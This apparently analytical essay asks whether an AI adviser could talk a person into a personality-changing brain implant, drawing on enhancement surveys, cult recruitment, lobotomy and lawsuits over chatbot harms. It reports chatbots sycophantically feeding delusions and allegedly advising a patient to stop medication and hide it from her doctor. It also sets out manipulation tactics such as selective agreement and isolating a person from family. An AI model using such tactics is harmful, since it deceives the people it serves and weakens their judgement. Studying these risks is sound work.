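People seem to resist changes to their character, such as the one Ruth's implant would make, more than most other changes. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, ran four studies of whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve their social, emotional and mental traits. They first had people rate how fundamental various traits are to personal identity. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists 19 traits in order, with reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness at the bottom and self-confidence, empathy and kindness at the top. Motivation and social comfort, both of which Ruth's implant would affect, came fifth and sixth from the top.

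People were much more reluctant to take a drug that would improve a fundamental trait than one that would improve a less fundamental trait, such as concentration. They most often mentioned concerns about authenticity. Whether people thought an enhancement was morally acceptable strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it.

That last result conflicts with the German one. Riis and colleagues asked about pills, while Wehrle and colleagues asked about devices connected to the brain, which may raise stronger moral feelings. In the embryo survey, younger people were more willing but not more approving, which fits Riis and colleagues' result better. If Riis and colleagues are right, the adviser could convince Ruth that there is nothing wrong with having the implant without making her any more willing to have it.

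The researchers then changed the advertising. When the tagline presented the drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people became more interested in altering a fundamental trait, and their preference for altering less fundamental traits disappeared. The new wording did this without adding any facts about the drug. An adviser that knew Ruth could write a better line for her, which might say that fear of disapproval has always kept the real Ruth from the work she loves.

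The result is limited because people can stop taking a pill, and saying they are interested in a drug doesn't commit them to taking it. Greater interest also doesn't mean that most people wanted the drug. The German research is at best a partial replication. It supports the idea that people are warier of changes to the mind than to movement or the senses, but it didn't cover emotional traits or test different advertisements.

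### The experience machine

The most drastic offer in these experiments comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give a person any experience they liked. The person would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and many philosophers took this refusal to show that people value reality as well as pleasure.

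Researchers later found that the answers vary greatly with the details. Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave it. Dan Weijers asked about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine, where he was much happier. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports both experiments and adds one in which the stranger would be equally happy either way. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Experience Machine*). The last two rows come from *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018).

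| Version of the offer | People asked | In favour of the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 79 | 16% |
| A short version of the original | not given | 29% |
| A pill in place of the machine | not given | 53% |
| Already inside, and life outside is a maximum-security prison | 24 | 87% |
| Already inside, and life outside is luxury in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| A stranger, half his life inside and happier there | 82 | about 55% |
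| A stranger, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
| A modernised version of the original | 140 | 42% |
| The same, with all family and friends already in machines | 101 | 68% |

De Brigard's results are the usual evidence that status quo bias explains the refusals. Half of the students offered a millionaire's life outside the machine said they would stay in it, although few people agree to enter one. With 24 students in each group, that 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13% as the share who chose reality after the reversal, but that figure applies only to the prison version.

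Weijers separated the causes of the change more carefully. Removing irrelevant details from Nozick's story raised support for the machine by 16 points. Asking about a stranger added 12 points, and giving that stranger a life already split between machine and reality added another 12. Only the last step isolates the effect of the status quo, but people may also be less attached to the status quo when they choose for somebody else. On this estimate, status quo bias explains between 12 and 24 of the 40 points, a substantial share that still leaves much of the refusal to other causes.

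One of those causes may be other people. Leaving the machine would have meant leaving everyone they knew, so De Brigard's students could have wanted to stay out of loyalty rather than bias. Weijers tested this in 2018 by telling some participants that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own. Support for plugging in rose by 26 points, far more than the 4 or 5 points that Meyer and colleagues got by quoting a high number of users. But the family and friends in Weijers's story had also left, as well as setting an example, so participants couldn't keep them by refusing the machine. Ruth would face a mild form of this if her friends all had implants and lost interest in her company, and much of the pressure on her would then not be persuasion.

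In Rowland's experiment, the machine offered no extra happiness, and 73 of 81 people still said that the stranger should choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that they had no way to answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. People seem to value reality for itself, but about half will give it up for enough pleasure, at least on a stranger's behalf.

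People may have found the pill less alarming because pills are familiar, which would make this another case where gentle presentation made a change more acceptable. The pill may also be a better offer, because someone who takes it stays in the real world with real friends. Ruth's implant is similar in this respect.

In Weijers's earlier test, about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine disregarded part of the description, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. A philosopher has reason to discount such answers, because Nozick could stipulate that his machine works. But nobody can guarantee Ruth's implant, so she would be right to have the same worry. Weijers also found in 2018 that people who had felt depressed more often in the previous week were more likely to favour plugging in. He tested many possible predictors, so this link may be due to chance. If it is real,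 the adviser would be more likely to persuade Ruth by raising the subject when she is unhappy.

### The reversal test

In 2006, Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias. Their method is to ask a person who thinks increasing some quantity would be bad whether reducing it would also be bad. Someone who says yes is claiming that the present amount is about right, and should be able to say why. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation.

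Ruth doesn't want an implant that would weaken her craving for approval, and she presumably wouldn't want one that strengthened it either. The test requires her to explain why the amount she happens to have is the best for her. She could answer that brain surgery is dangerous in either case, and that her job and friendships have grown up around the person she is now. These are reasonable answers, and the test doesn't refute them.

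Bostrom and Ord added a second version that removes the burden of changing from the comparison. Suppose an illness starts to increase Ruth's craving for approval, and she accepts the implant to keep it at its old level. Years later the illness clears up, and her craving will fall below the old level unless she takes a drug to prevent it. If she wouldn't take the drug, she doesn't object to the weaker craving, so her present refusal must come from the surgery, the risk or habit.

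The main objection is that preferring what already exists is not always a bias. Parents wouldn't exchange their daughter for a slightly kinder child, because they love the one they have, and they don't need a theory of the ideal amount of kindness to justify that. Ruth may be attached to her own character in a similar way. If so, asking what level of craving is best misses what she cares about. The objection has some force, but it doesn't apply equally to every trait. People go to therapy to get rid of lifelong habits and are glad when it works. Ruth would have to decide whether her craving for approval is part of the self she wants to keep or more like a bad habit, and the adviser would have plenty of opportunity to influence how she sees it.

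If De Brigard is right, Ruth would also prefer the status quo after the operation, when it would include the implant. She might refuse to give the implant up even if removal were safe. This is another reason to treat her later endorsement as weak evidence.

### Hypothetical offers and real ones

All of these people were responding to hypothetical offers. Stated willingness usually shrinks when acting on it takes effort, as it did among the Chinese parents in the vaccination trial. The embryo surveys show a similar gap. Of the people Furrer and colleagues surveyed, 82% had at least a slight interest in screening if they were already having IVF, but only 30% would probably or definitely consider having IVF to get it. The figure of 20% of Americans who wanted a brain chip may therefore overstate how many would have had the operation in 2021.

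Refusals can also be misleading, because people are judging something they have never seen. Meyer and colleagues give the example of IVF. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans objected to it. In 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born, more than 60% supported it and would consider using it. By 2022 only 6% thought it morally wrong. News of one healthy baby apparently changed public opinion when arguments had not, without a superhuman persuader.

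Brain implants may not follow the same course as IVF. IVF treats infertility without changing the patient's character. People also retell its history because it ended in acceptance, and the Pew surveys found no similar movement toward acceptance of brain chips over five years. However, six in ten Americans told Pew that most people would feel pressure to get a brain chip if the chips became widespread.

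### Which refusals might give way

Refusals that depend on the present state of the technology look weakest. In Pew's survey, 59% said that brain chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, and 53% said so about chips that didn't require surgery. These respondents may still find the chips unacceptable, but engineers could meet both conditions without persuading anyone. Refusals that depend on an unfamiliar description, or on nobody else having accepted yet, also look fragile.

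Religious objections are probably much firmer. Someone who thinks implants are morally wrong has no obvious reason to change their mind when the device gets smaller. But many Americans objected to IVF before it existed, and it is hard to tell from a poll which moral objections people would keep.

People's reluctance to alter central traits is harder to classify. It is strong when they first hear the offer, and it concerns something they care about deeply, yet a new tagline removed the difference in reluctance between central traits and others. Perhaps people object to becoming someone else but are willing to become more themselves, in which case almost any change could be flatteringly described as the latter. None of these experiments tested the new description on people who had already thought about a particular change and repeatedly refused it.

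Ruth's refusal could be of either kind. If she mostly fears the operation, her adviser can wait for a safer device and tell her when one is available. If she thinks that caring what her friends think of her is part of being a good friend, a safer device won't help, and the adviser would have to change her idea of friendship first.

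## Historical cases of people persuaded into drastic change by other people

Human persuaders have sometimes changed people's ideas about family, sex and friendship so thoroughly that those people took drastic action. Religious leaders have persuaded followers to leave their children or accept castration, and doctors have persuaded families to agree to damaging brain surgery. These cases involve real decisions, whereas survey respondents only imagine what they would do. But the historical record mostly covers people who agreed, and we seldom know how many others heard the same appeal and refused.

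### Recruitment to the Unification Church

The best count of refusals comes from research on the Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. In the 1970s its young Western members, known as Moonies, gave up careers to sell flowers in the street and agreed to marry people they had never met. Anxious parents heard that the church's techniques were almost impossible to resist or reverse. Some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they renounced the faith.

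Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, lived in the Unification Church's centres for days or weeks at a time and interviewed a random sample of its British members, usually for eight hours or more. For her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), she also followed more than a thousand people who signed up for the church's live-in workshops in and around London in 1979. Barker (2011) reports in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* that 90% of them resisted the pressure to join, and that most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years. According to The Spectator's review of the book (1984), 4% of the workshop group were full-time members two years later.

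Hardly any of these people would have become Moonies without meeting the church, so roughly 10% were persuaded to join and 4% to stay. Those rates are high for one weekend, given how much members had to give up. However, everyone at the workshops was already interested enough to attend. According to a commentator quoted in Wikipedia's article *The Making of a Moonie*, fewer than one in 200 people who ever visited a Moonie centre were still in the movement two years later.

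An American study of a 21-day series of workshops, *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), found a similar pattern. After the first two days 71% dropped out, and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker ties to people outside the group than those who dropped out late, but they didn't believe the church's teaching any more or feel any closer to the group. If that holds more widely, Ruth's friends and her sister may protect her better than her own doubts about the adviser's arguments.

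### The dispute over brainwashing

Barker concluded that the church's techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible". Most sociologists who studied such groups also rejected the idea of brainwashing, while its supporters were mainly psychologists and psychiatrists. In *Religious Movements*, Barker (1986) objects that these supporters had rarely studied current members. They relied heavily on former members, especially those who had been deprogrammed, who condemned their old groups much more strongly than people who had left on their own. Barker also reports that psychological tests gave little support to the rival idea that only abnormally weak people join.

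Researchers who study coercive groups reply that 4% is an impressive result. Only about 1% of the people at the evangelist Billy Graham's mass meetings came forward to commit themselves, and even those people then went home to their jobs and families. The researchers add that no one serious has claimed mind control works on everyone. They compare mind control to a fishing net, which is real even though most fish swim through the holes.

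The comparison is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, because the theory would be consistent with any number of escapes. The sociologists Benjamin Zablocki and Stephen Kent suggested, more usefully, that intense control serves mainly to keep members rather than to recruit them. On that view, workshop figures measure the wrong thing, because they cover strangers who could go home on Sunday, whereas Ruth has been with her adviser for six years. Barker's figures partly weaken this objection, since most of the people who joined also left.

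The church's camp in Boonville, California, had a reputation for being more systematic and effective than the British workshops. The New York Review of Books describes a recruit there, Chris Edwards, who became a full-time Moonie barely six weeks after his first dinner with the group. A member listened in when he phoned home.

In 1978, Jim Jones and more than 900 of his followers died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, most of them by poison. No one can say how many of the deaths were due to persuasion, though believers in mind control often cite the case. The community had rehearsed the suicide several times. But nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, adults squirted poison into the babies' mouths, and several people died of gunshot wounds while trying to escape.

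Both sides in this dispute accept that most people don't join, so neither supports the claim that this persuasion is irresistible. They disagree about whether the minority who do join have really made a choice.

### Castration in Heaven's Gate

Heaven's Gate was an American group whose leaders, Marshall Applewhite and Bonnie Nettles, taught that followers could leave human life behind and join advanced beings in space. In March 1997, Applewhite and 38 followers killed themselves in a rented house in California. The Los Angeles Times' *Cult Left No Survivors, Police Say* (1997) reports that eight of the 18 dead men, including Applewhite, had been castrated some time before. The group believed that sexual organs were useless at the next level of existence and could keep a person from reaching it.

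These men were the ones who remained after two decades of selection. At one meeting in Los Angeles in 1975, about 25 of the 80 people joined, a much higher rate than at Barker's workshops, though many early recruits had been looking for a spiritual path for years. The group grew to several hundred followers in the mid-1970s. In 1976 the leaders stopped recruiting for a time and held a core of a few dozen to strict rules, including a ban on sex. Most of those who died had joined in the 1970s, according to Crime Library's *The Heaven's Gate Cult*, and eight in the 1990s.

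The cult's members had also cut themselves off from their families. The Seattle Times' *Cult Members* (1997) describes a postal sorter who abandoned her children, including newborn twins. It reports that some families had heard almost nothing from members for months or even decades.

Even in this group, only seven of Applewhite's 17 male followers were castrated, although the other ten were devoted enough to die with him. Nobody knows whether those ten refused or whether Applewhite ever pressed them to have the operation. A former nurse in the group performed the first castration, which nearly killed the patient and led at least one member to leave. Another member, Richard Ford, left a few weeks before the suicides because he disagreed with the plan.

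### The Skoptsy

The Skoptsy, a Russian sect that emerged in the late eighteenth century, practised castration on a large scale. They believed that sexual organs were a result of original sin and that removing them was the surest way to salvation. Men usually had the testicles removed first, and some later had the penis removed too. Some women had their nipples, breasts or parts of the external genitals removed.

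*The Skoptsy* (Cyrocki, 2026) cites a nineteenth-century count of 5,444 members of the sect, of whom 703 men and 100 women had been castrated, or about 18% of the male members and 7% of the female members. Members could also practise "spiritual castration", giving up sex without the operation. However, *Economic effects of voluntary religious castration on the informal provision of cooperation* (Maltsev, 2022) says the sect required castration of everyone who joined. Practice probably differed between communities, and the sect's secrecy makes every figure doubtful. *From Heresy to Harm* (Engelstein) cites a German scholar who in 1909 put total membership, including people who had not had the operation, at no more than 100,000, which would have been less than one in a thousand of the Russian Empire's population.

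Only some of these operations resulted from persuasion. Engelstein writes that some adults clearly chose castration and others were convinced to accept it, but that nobody can establish how much coercion there was. Many of those castrated were children, including converts' children and young apprentices whom the sect allegedly kept from their families. Some communities reportedly told members who had not had the operation to have it or leave. The sect also bought serfs their freedom if they agreed to castration, and gave poor recruits jobs, housing and interest-free loans. A serf who accepted castration in exchange for freedom may not have believed the sect's theology.

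The recruits were also unusual among Russians. Maltsev cites an official report that the sect attracted many childless widowers and infertile men, who had less to lose. A newcomer had to answer questions about his resolve for several hours before he could take the oath, which probably put off anyone only half convinced. An AI trying to spread implants could likewise start with the people who would give up least by accepting one.

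In court, some members claimed to have lost their genitals in accidents or assaults, to hide their link with the sect. But Engelstein writes that almost all of those who had come to the sect as children said they had sought castration freely, and Maltsev reports that arrested members expressed no regret. This later endorsement is particularly doubtful. Members had sworn to protect the sect, and it would have been very hard for a man to conclude that it had all been a mistake when his voice and body showed what he had done and he could expect insults or beatings from outsiders if he left.

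### The missing failures

We know about Applewhite and Kondraty Selivanov, the founder of the Skoptsy, because people followed them. A preacher who urged castration on his village and persuaded nobody would probably not have been recorded. Any argument from exceptional persuaders therefore relies on a record of successes that leaves out the failed attempts.

One recorded failure involved the Khlysty, the older sect Selivanov came from. Some members followed him, but the Khlysty carried on as a separate sect, and members hostile to his new teaching betrayed him to the authorities. The Khlysty had already given up sex, meat and alcohol, so they should have been among the easiest people in Russia to persuade.

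Successful cases can also be missing from the record. Cyrocki writes that only the person who performed a castration and the person who underwent it were apparently supposed to know about it, so there may have been more castrations than the police discovered. Persuasion of this kind still seems to have been rare, but it is much less clear how rare it would be among people who spent years with a skilled persuader.

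### Doctors' recommendations

Ruth's adviser is more like a doctor than a prophet, because people have good reasons to trust doctors and usually benefit from doing so. In a large US government survey in 2018, about three quarters of teenagers whose parents remembered a doctor or nurse recommending HPV vaccination had started it, compared with just under half of the others. Some of that gap must arise because willing parents are more likely to raise the subject and remember the answer.

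A 2017 randomised trial by Noel Brewer and colleagues in 30 American clinics gives a smaller but more reliable figure. Staff at some clinics learned to announce that a child was due for the HPV vaccine, as if vaccination were routine, while staff at others learned to invite an open conversation about it. Compared with clinics that had no training, the announcements raised the share of 11- and 12-year-olds who started vaccination by 5.4 percentage points, but the conversations made no clear difference. A doctor's authority may therefore work best when the doctor doesn't seem to be trying to persuade anyone.

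In 2013, Douglas Opel and colleagues analysed 111 recorded discussions about vaccines between parents and children's doctors. If the doctor assumed the child would be vaccinated, 26% of parents resisted. If the doctor asked what the parents wanted to do, 83% resisted, though doctors may have asked mainly when they expected resistance. When doctors repeated their recommendation to parents who had resisted, 47% of those parents accepted.

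Vaccines are good for children, so parents who defer to the doctor usually do well. In 2002, Andrea Gurmankin and colleagues tested the effect of bad advice, using hypothetical medical choices in which one option was clearly better for the patient's health. When a doctor recommended the worse option, people were more likely to choose it. If Ruth's adviser has that kind of authority, it might need fewer arguments to persuade her than the policy experiments suggest.

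### Lobotomy

Lobotomy shows how widely medical authority can spread a harmful and irreversible change. The operation was meant to relieve mental illness by cutting connections in the front of the brain. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced it in 1935 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 1949. In the United States, where Walter Freeman was its main promoter, surgeons and psychiatrists performed roughly 40,000 to 50,000 lobotomies. Some patients became calmer, but many lost initiative and depth of feeling, and some died.

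Freeman's energy and showmanship helped lobotomy spread, but so did overcrowded mental hospitals and the shortage of other treatments. A family that asked for a second opinion might well hear the same recommendation. Lobotomy declined quickly after effective drugs arrived in the mid-1950s, which suggests that many families had agreed because they saw no alternative. Their consent is therefore weak evidence about a healthy person like Ruth.

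Many lobotomy patients didn't make the decision themselves. Howard Dully was 12 when Walter Freeman operated on him in 1960. His stepmother had complained about his behaviour, and his father signed the consent form. When doctors criticised Freeman at a meeting the following year, he reportedly produced a box of several hundred Christmas cards from former patients. Some of those patients were probably better off. But the operation could also make patients less inclined to object to anything, so the cards couldn't show that it had been a good idea.

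### Cochlear implants

Many Deaf people resisted, with some success, the medical recommendation that deaf children receive cochlear implants. These surgically placed devices stimulate the hearing nerve and give a deaf person some access to sound. When American regulators approved them for children from the age of two in 1990, most doctors considered them a valuable treatment, but the National Association of the Deaf condemned the approval. Its members used sign language and regarded themselves as a community with its own culture (hence the capital D), so they rejected the idea that a deaf child needed repair.

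Deaf people who opposed cochlear implants were in a good position to refuse them, because they had friends, marriages and schools in which deafness was normal and could answer the doctors' arguments from their own experience. But in 2000 the National Association of the Deaf accepted implants as one option among several.

But Deaf adults didn't make most of the decisions about implants. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, who usually knew little about Deaf life and got their information from doctors. In several rich countries, most children born profoundly deaf now receive implants. A change can therefore become common even if its strongest opponents are never persuaded, when other people decide for the next generation.

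### Which of these conditions an AI could reproduce

Several conditions recur in these cases, and an AI could supply some of them more easily than a human can.

| Condition | Example | Could an AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention at all hours | Moonie hosts who never left a guest alone | Yes, for millions of people at once |
| Patience | About two decades in Heaven's Gate | Yes |
| Knowledge of the person | Leaders who lived with their followers | Yes, if the person confides in it |
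| Authority | Doctors and prophets | Yes, after years of good advice |
| Companions who have already accepted | Both castration sects | Partly, by introducing or inventing them |
| Isolation from other opinions | Heaven's Gate | Partly, by encouraging quarrels or replacing friends |
| A shared household and livelihood | The Skoptsy | Not by default |
| Physical control | Jonestown | Not by default |

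The Moonies could give attention to only a limited number of guests, because each guest needed hosts. An AI would not have that limit, so a great many people could accept a change even if its persuasion rate were low. If 50 million people were as receptive as those who attended the London workshops, and the AI matched the workshops' 4% success rate, two million people would accept. That would be a step towards wide acceptance, though the other 48 million would have refused or changed their minds.

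The conditions an AI lacks probably matter. Ruth sleeps in her own home, earns her own living and can close the app, and nobody will beat her in the street for leaving. She still sees people who think the implant is a bad idea. Her adviser could weaken that protection by worsening her quarrel with her sister, and something similar may have contributed to delusions linked to chatbots. Isolating her as completely as Heaven's Gate isolated its members would be harder, unless the adviser also controlled her work or money.

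But living together may matter less once people are convinced. Within a year of the Heaven's Gate suicides, at least three former members had also killed themselves, though they no longer lived with the group and their teacher was dead.

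## Case reports and usage data from AI systems in public use

Chatbots can already give people the round-the-clock attention that Moonie hosts gave their guests. By October 2025, more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. After weeks or months of conversation, a small number of users have developed delusions, a new idea of who they are or a determination to do something drastic. Some of these conversations lasted far longer than any in the experiments, and users made real decisions afterwards. However, there was no control group, and many of the details come from people who are suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

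### Delusions and new identities

Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old Canadian, used ChatGPT for more than two years without trouble. In a lawsuit reported by Fortune (2025), he alleges that it then began to manipulate him and drew him into delusions, although he had no history of mental illness. The New York Times had read his chat log and reported his story that August. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, Brooks became convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which told him it was very unlikely to be real.

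Brooks's escape supports the idea that one AI system can protect people from another. But he took three weeks to consult a rival system, and his earlier checks failed because he relied on the original system to check its own claims.

Other plaintiffs make similar claims. *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025) describes a Wisconsin man with no previous diagnosis who says ChatGPT's influence put him in hospital for more than 60 days with mania and delusions. A student in Georgia alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was an oracle, in what *Lawsuit* (Farivar, 2026) counted as the 11th known suit against OpenAI over a mental breakdown. Another suit, described in *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Dupré, 2026), alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who later took her own life.

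In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents people harmed by technology, announced three more suits. Two plaintiffs say that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic, and one of them had longed to communicate with someone who had died. The third suit concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of philosophical conversations with the chatbot.

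Lawyers write complaints to win cases, so a published medical case is a useful comparison. In 2025 the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues in San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors read the conversations, in which the chatbot assured her that she wasn't crazy. But she had also gone a long time without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant. Either can contribute to psychosis, so nobody can say whether she would have become ill without the chatbot.

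Several plaintiffs stress that they had never been mentally ill before. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because everyone who develops psychosis has a first episode, often in their late teens or twenties. It is stronger evidence in the case of Brooks, who was well past that age.

### How agreement builds on itself

The usual explanation for these cases is a combination of sycophancy, a vulnerable user and a very long conversation. Suppose someone who is lonely and sleeping badly tells a chatbot that a series of coincidences seems to mean something. The chatbot agrees, partly because its training rewarded replies that users liked. The person takes this as independent confirmation, adds to the theory and asks again. A language model writes each reply to fit the conversation so far, so its earlier agreement makes further agreement more likely. The conversation can also go on longer than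 one with a friend, who would eventually lose interest, show concern or need to sleep.

Many of the complaints involve GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. In one widely shared reply, it congratulated a user on having stopped their medication. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *SpecEval* that this behaviour went against OpenAI's own published rules, and that the company blamed the way it had weighted feedback signals in training. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Brooks's three weeks came afterwards, in May, so the ordinary version was evidently agreeable enough for his case to happen without the faulty update.

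When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company soon restored the old model for paying customers. Some missed its writing style, but others said they had lost a friend. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuit as Texas Couple Alleges ChatGPT Role* reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, citing low usage. Users protested again, although OpenAI had said that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day.

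The protesters' attachment to GPT-4o was real and gave them a reason to defend it. Their years with the model had helped form the preferences by which they judged it, which is a mild form of the problem with later endorsement. But too few users were this attached to prevent the model's retirement, even though keeping it would have cost users only a subscription.

Sycophancy also differs from persuasion towards a goal. A purely sycophantic adviser would agree with Ruth that the implant is a terrible idea. The delusion cases show that a chatbot can help take someone a very long way, but largely in a direction the person suggested or welcomed. To get Ruth to have the operation, an AI would have to agree with her selectively. It could respond warmly whenever she complained about needing approval and let the subject drop whenever she defended her refusal. Most people have mixed feelings about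 themselves, so this might work on many, but the delusion cases don't show whether it would.

### Medicines and medical decisions

The case closest to Ruth's situation involves epilepsy medication. Bowen Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had severe epilepsy and seldom went out. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) describes how she came to rely on ChatGPT, and by 2025 she was sending it more than 1,500 messages a week. Citing the New York Times investigation of her chat log, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *患者与ChatGPT三年27万条对话* (2026) that she and ChatGPT exchanged more than 270,000 messages over three years, on subjects from relationships to health insurance. She had come to see it as a friend and phoned her parents less often.

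Wan was losing her job and feared that her trouble with memory and speech would make it hard to find another. She asked ChatGPT to help her reduce her anti-seizure medication. According to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026), it allegedly drew up a plan to take her off the drug in about 25 days and later sped it up. When she had seizures and other symptoms, it allegedly called them part of her recovery, and at one point it advised her not to tell her doctor what she was doing. In the log, she asked about her concerns at least 158 times, and the chatbot only occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them.

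After she stopped taking the drug, she asked whether to go back on it. ChatGPT told her to stay off it the next day as well, 凤凰网 reports. She died in February 2026 of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. OpenAI says the model she used is no longer available and newer ones are better. No court has yet decided whether the advice contributed to her death. Stopping medication can cause dangerous seizures, but people whose epilepsy is as hard to control as hers have a higher risk of dying this way regardless.

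ChatGPT didn't have to overcome a refusal, because Wan wanted the change and asked for the plan. It seems to have kept her going through repeated doubts. The one-conversation experiments couldn't measure this kind of influence, and it could matter a great deal to Ruth if she ever said yes. Between her first appointment and the operation, she might have dozens of second thoughts and would probably take most of them to her adviser.

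Wan could act on the advice at home, one day at a time, without anyone's permission, but Ruth would need a surgeon, who would see her in person and might refuse to operate.

Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, is suing OpenAI over reassurance from ChatGPT that allegedly kept him from getting treatment. *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* (Small, 2026) reports that ChatGPT stopped recommending that he see a doctor for his dizzy spells and told him to trust that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail." He spent weeks in a recliner before going to hospital with a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. According to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, the suit also alleges that the chatbot encouraged him to ignore friends and family who urged him to get help. If so, it weakened the influence of the people most likely to correct its advice.

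The chatbot's early caution didn't last in Winters's case, and allegedly didn't in a case about illegal drugs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a complaint that ChatGPT at first refused to advise a young man on drug use, but began to do so after OpenAI updated the model. He later died of an overdose. A company's written rules are also not a reliable guide to how its model behaves. Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 against OpenAI's own rules and found that its answers complied 79% of the time on average, and less often on some subjects, including regulated advice such as medical advice. The AI that graded the answers applied the rules very literally, so some of these failures were harmless. For instance, it marked models down for explaining how to resuscitate someone.

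For the same reason, asking a model whether people should enhance themselves or merge with machines would be a poor test of what it would encourage. A model that gives a balanced answer to a stranger's first question could still, a thousand messages later, enthusiastically support someone who badly wants an implant.

Healthy people who are only curious can also harm themselves with a chatbot's help. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had recommended the swap or he had misunderstood its answer.

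None of these cases involves surgery or an implant. The people wanted to think more clearly, eat better or be reassured that nothing was wrong, and chatbots helped them pursue those aims. In the British trial of personal advice, researchers filtered out harmful suggestions. These cases give some idea of what can happen without an effective filter.

### How common such conversations are

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* gave the first large-scale figures. The company estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, those percentages come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

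The numbers are large, but they don't show that ChatGPT makes people ill. OpenAI's figure of about one user in 1,400 could easily arise without the chatbot harming anyone, because people who are already ill use it too. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, which is only one of the illnesses that cause psychosis. The true number could be higher than OpenAI's estimate, because many people with delusions never mention them to a chatbot. It could also be lower, because OpenAI warns that even an accurate test for something so rare can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

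The figures also depend on how a company trains its models. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%.

The Anthropic study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers used AI models to read them. One model discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest for three kinds of risk. The researchers called these risks "disempowerment potential" because a conversation can carry the risk without doing any harm. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

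| Kind of risk | What counted as severe | Severe cases | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions in different areas of life to the AI | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

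(The last column also includes conversations in which the risk was only moderate, which is why its figure for actions is slightly higher than the one for severe cases.)

These rates are per conversation, so they are hard to compare with OpenAI's, which are per person. If severe belief distortion occurred at random, someone who had two conversations a day would encounter it about once every two years, but it is probably concentrated among a much smaller group who talk about certain subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

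The conversations fit the usual explanation well. Claude most often distorted users' beliefs by sycophantically agreeing with them, and rarely by inventing things outright. In most of these conversations, the distortion grew over time. Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and then ended relationships, moved home or confronted the supposed conspirators. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and regretted it at once. In most cases, users had asked for what they got. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their judgement, with Claude going along instead of encouraging them to use it.

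Harm was more likely when the user was vulnerable or dependent on the AI, but the factors most strongly linked with signs of actual harm were emotional attachment and treating the AI as an authority. Ruth isn't dramatically dependent on her adviser, but six years of good advice have given it a lot of authority. The link is only a correlation, however, and in the severe cases of treating the AI as an authority, some users called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

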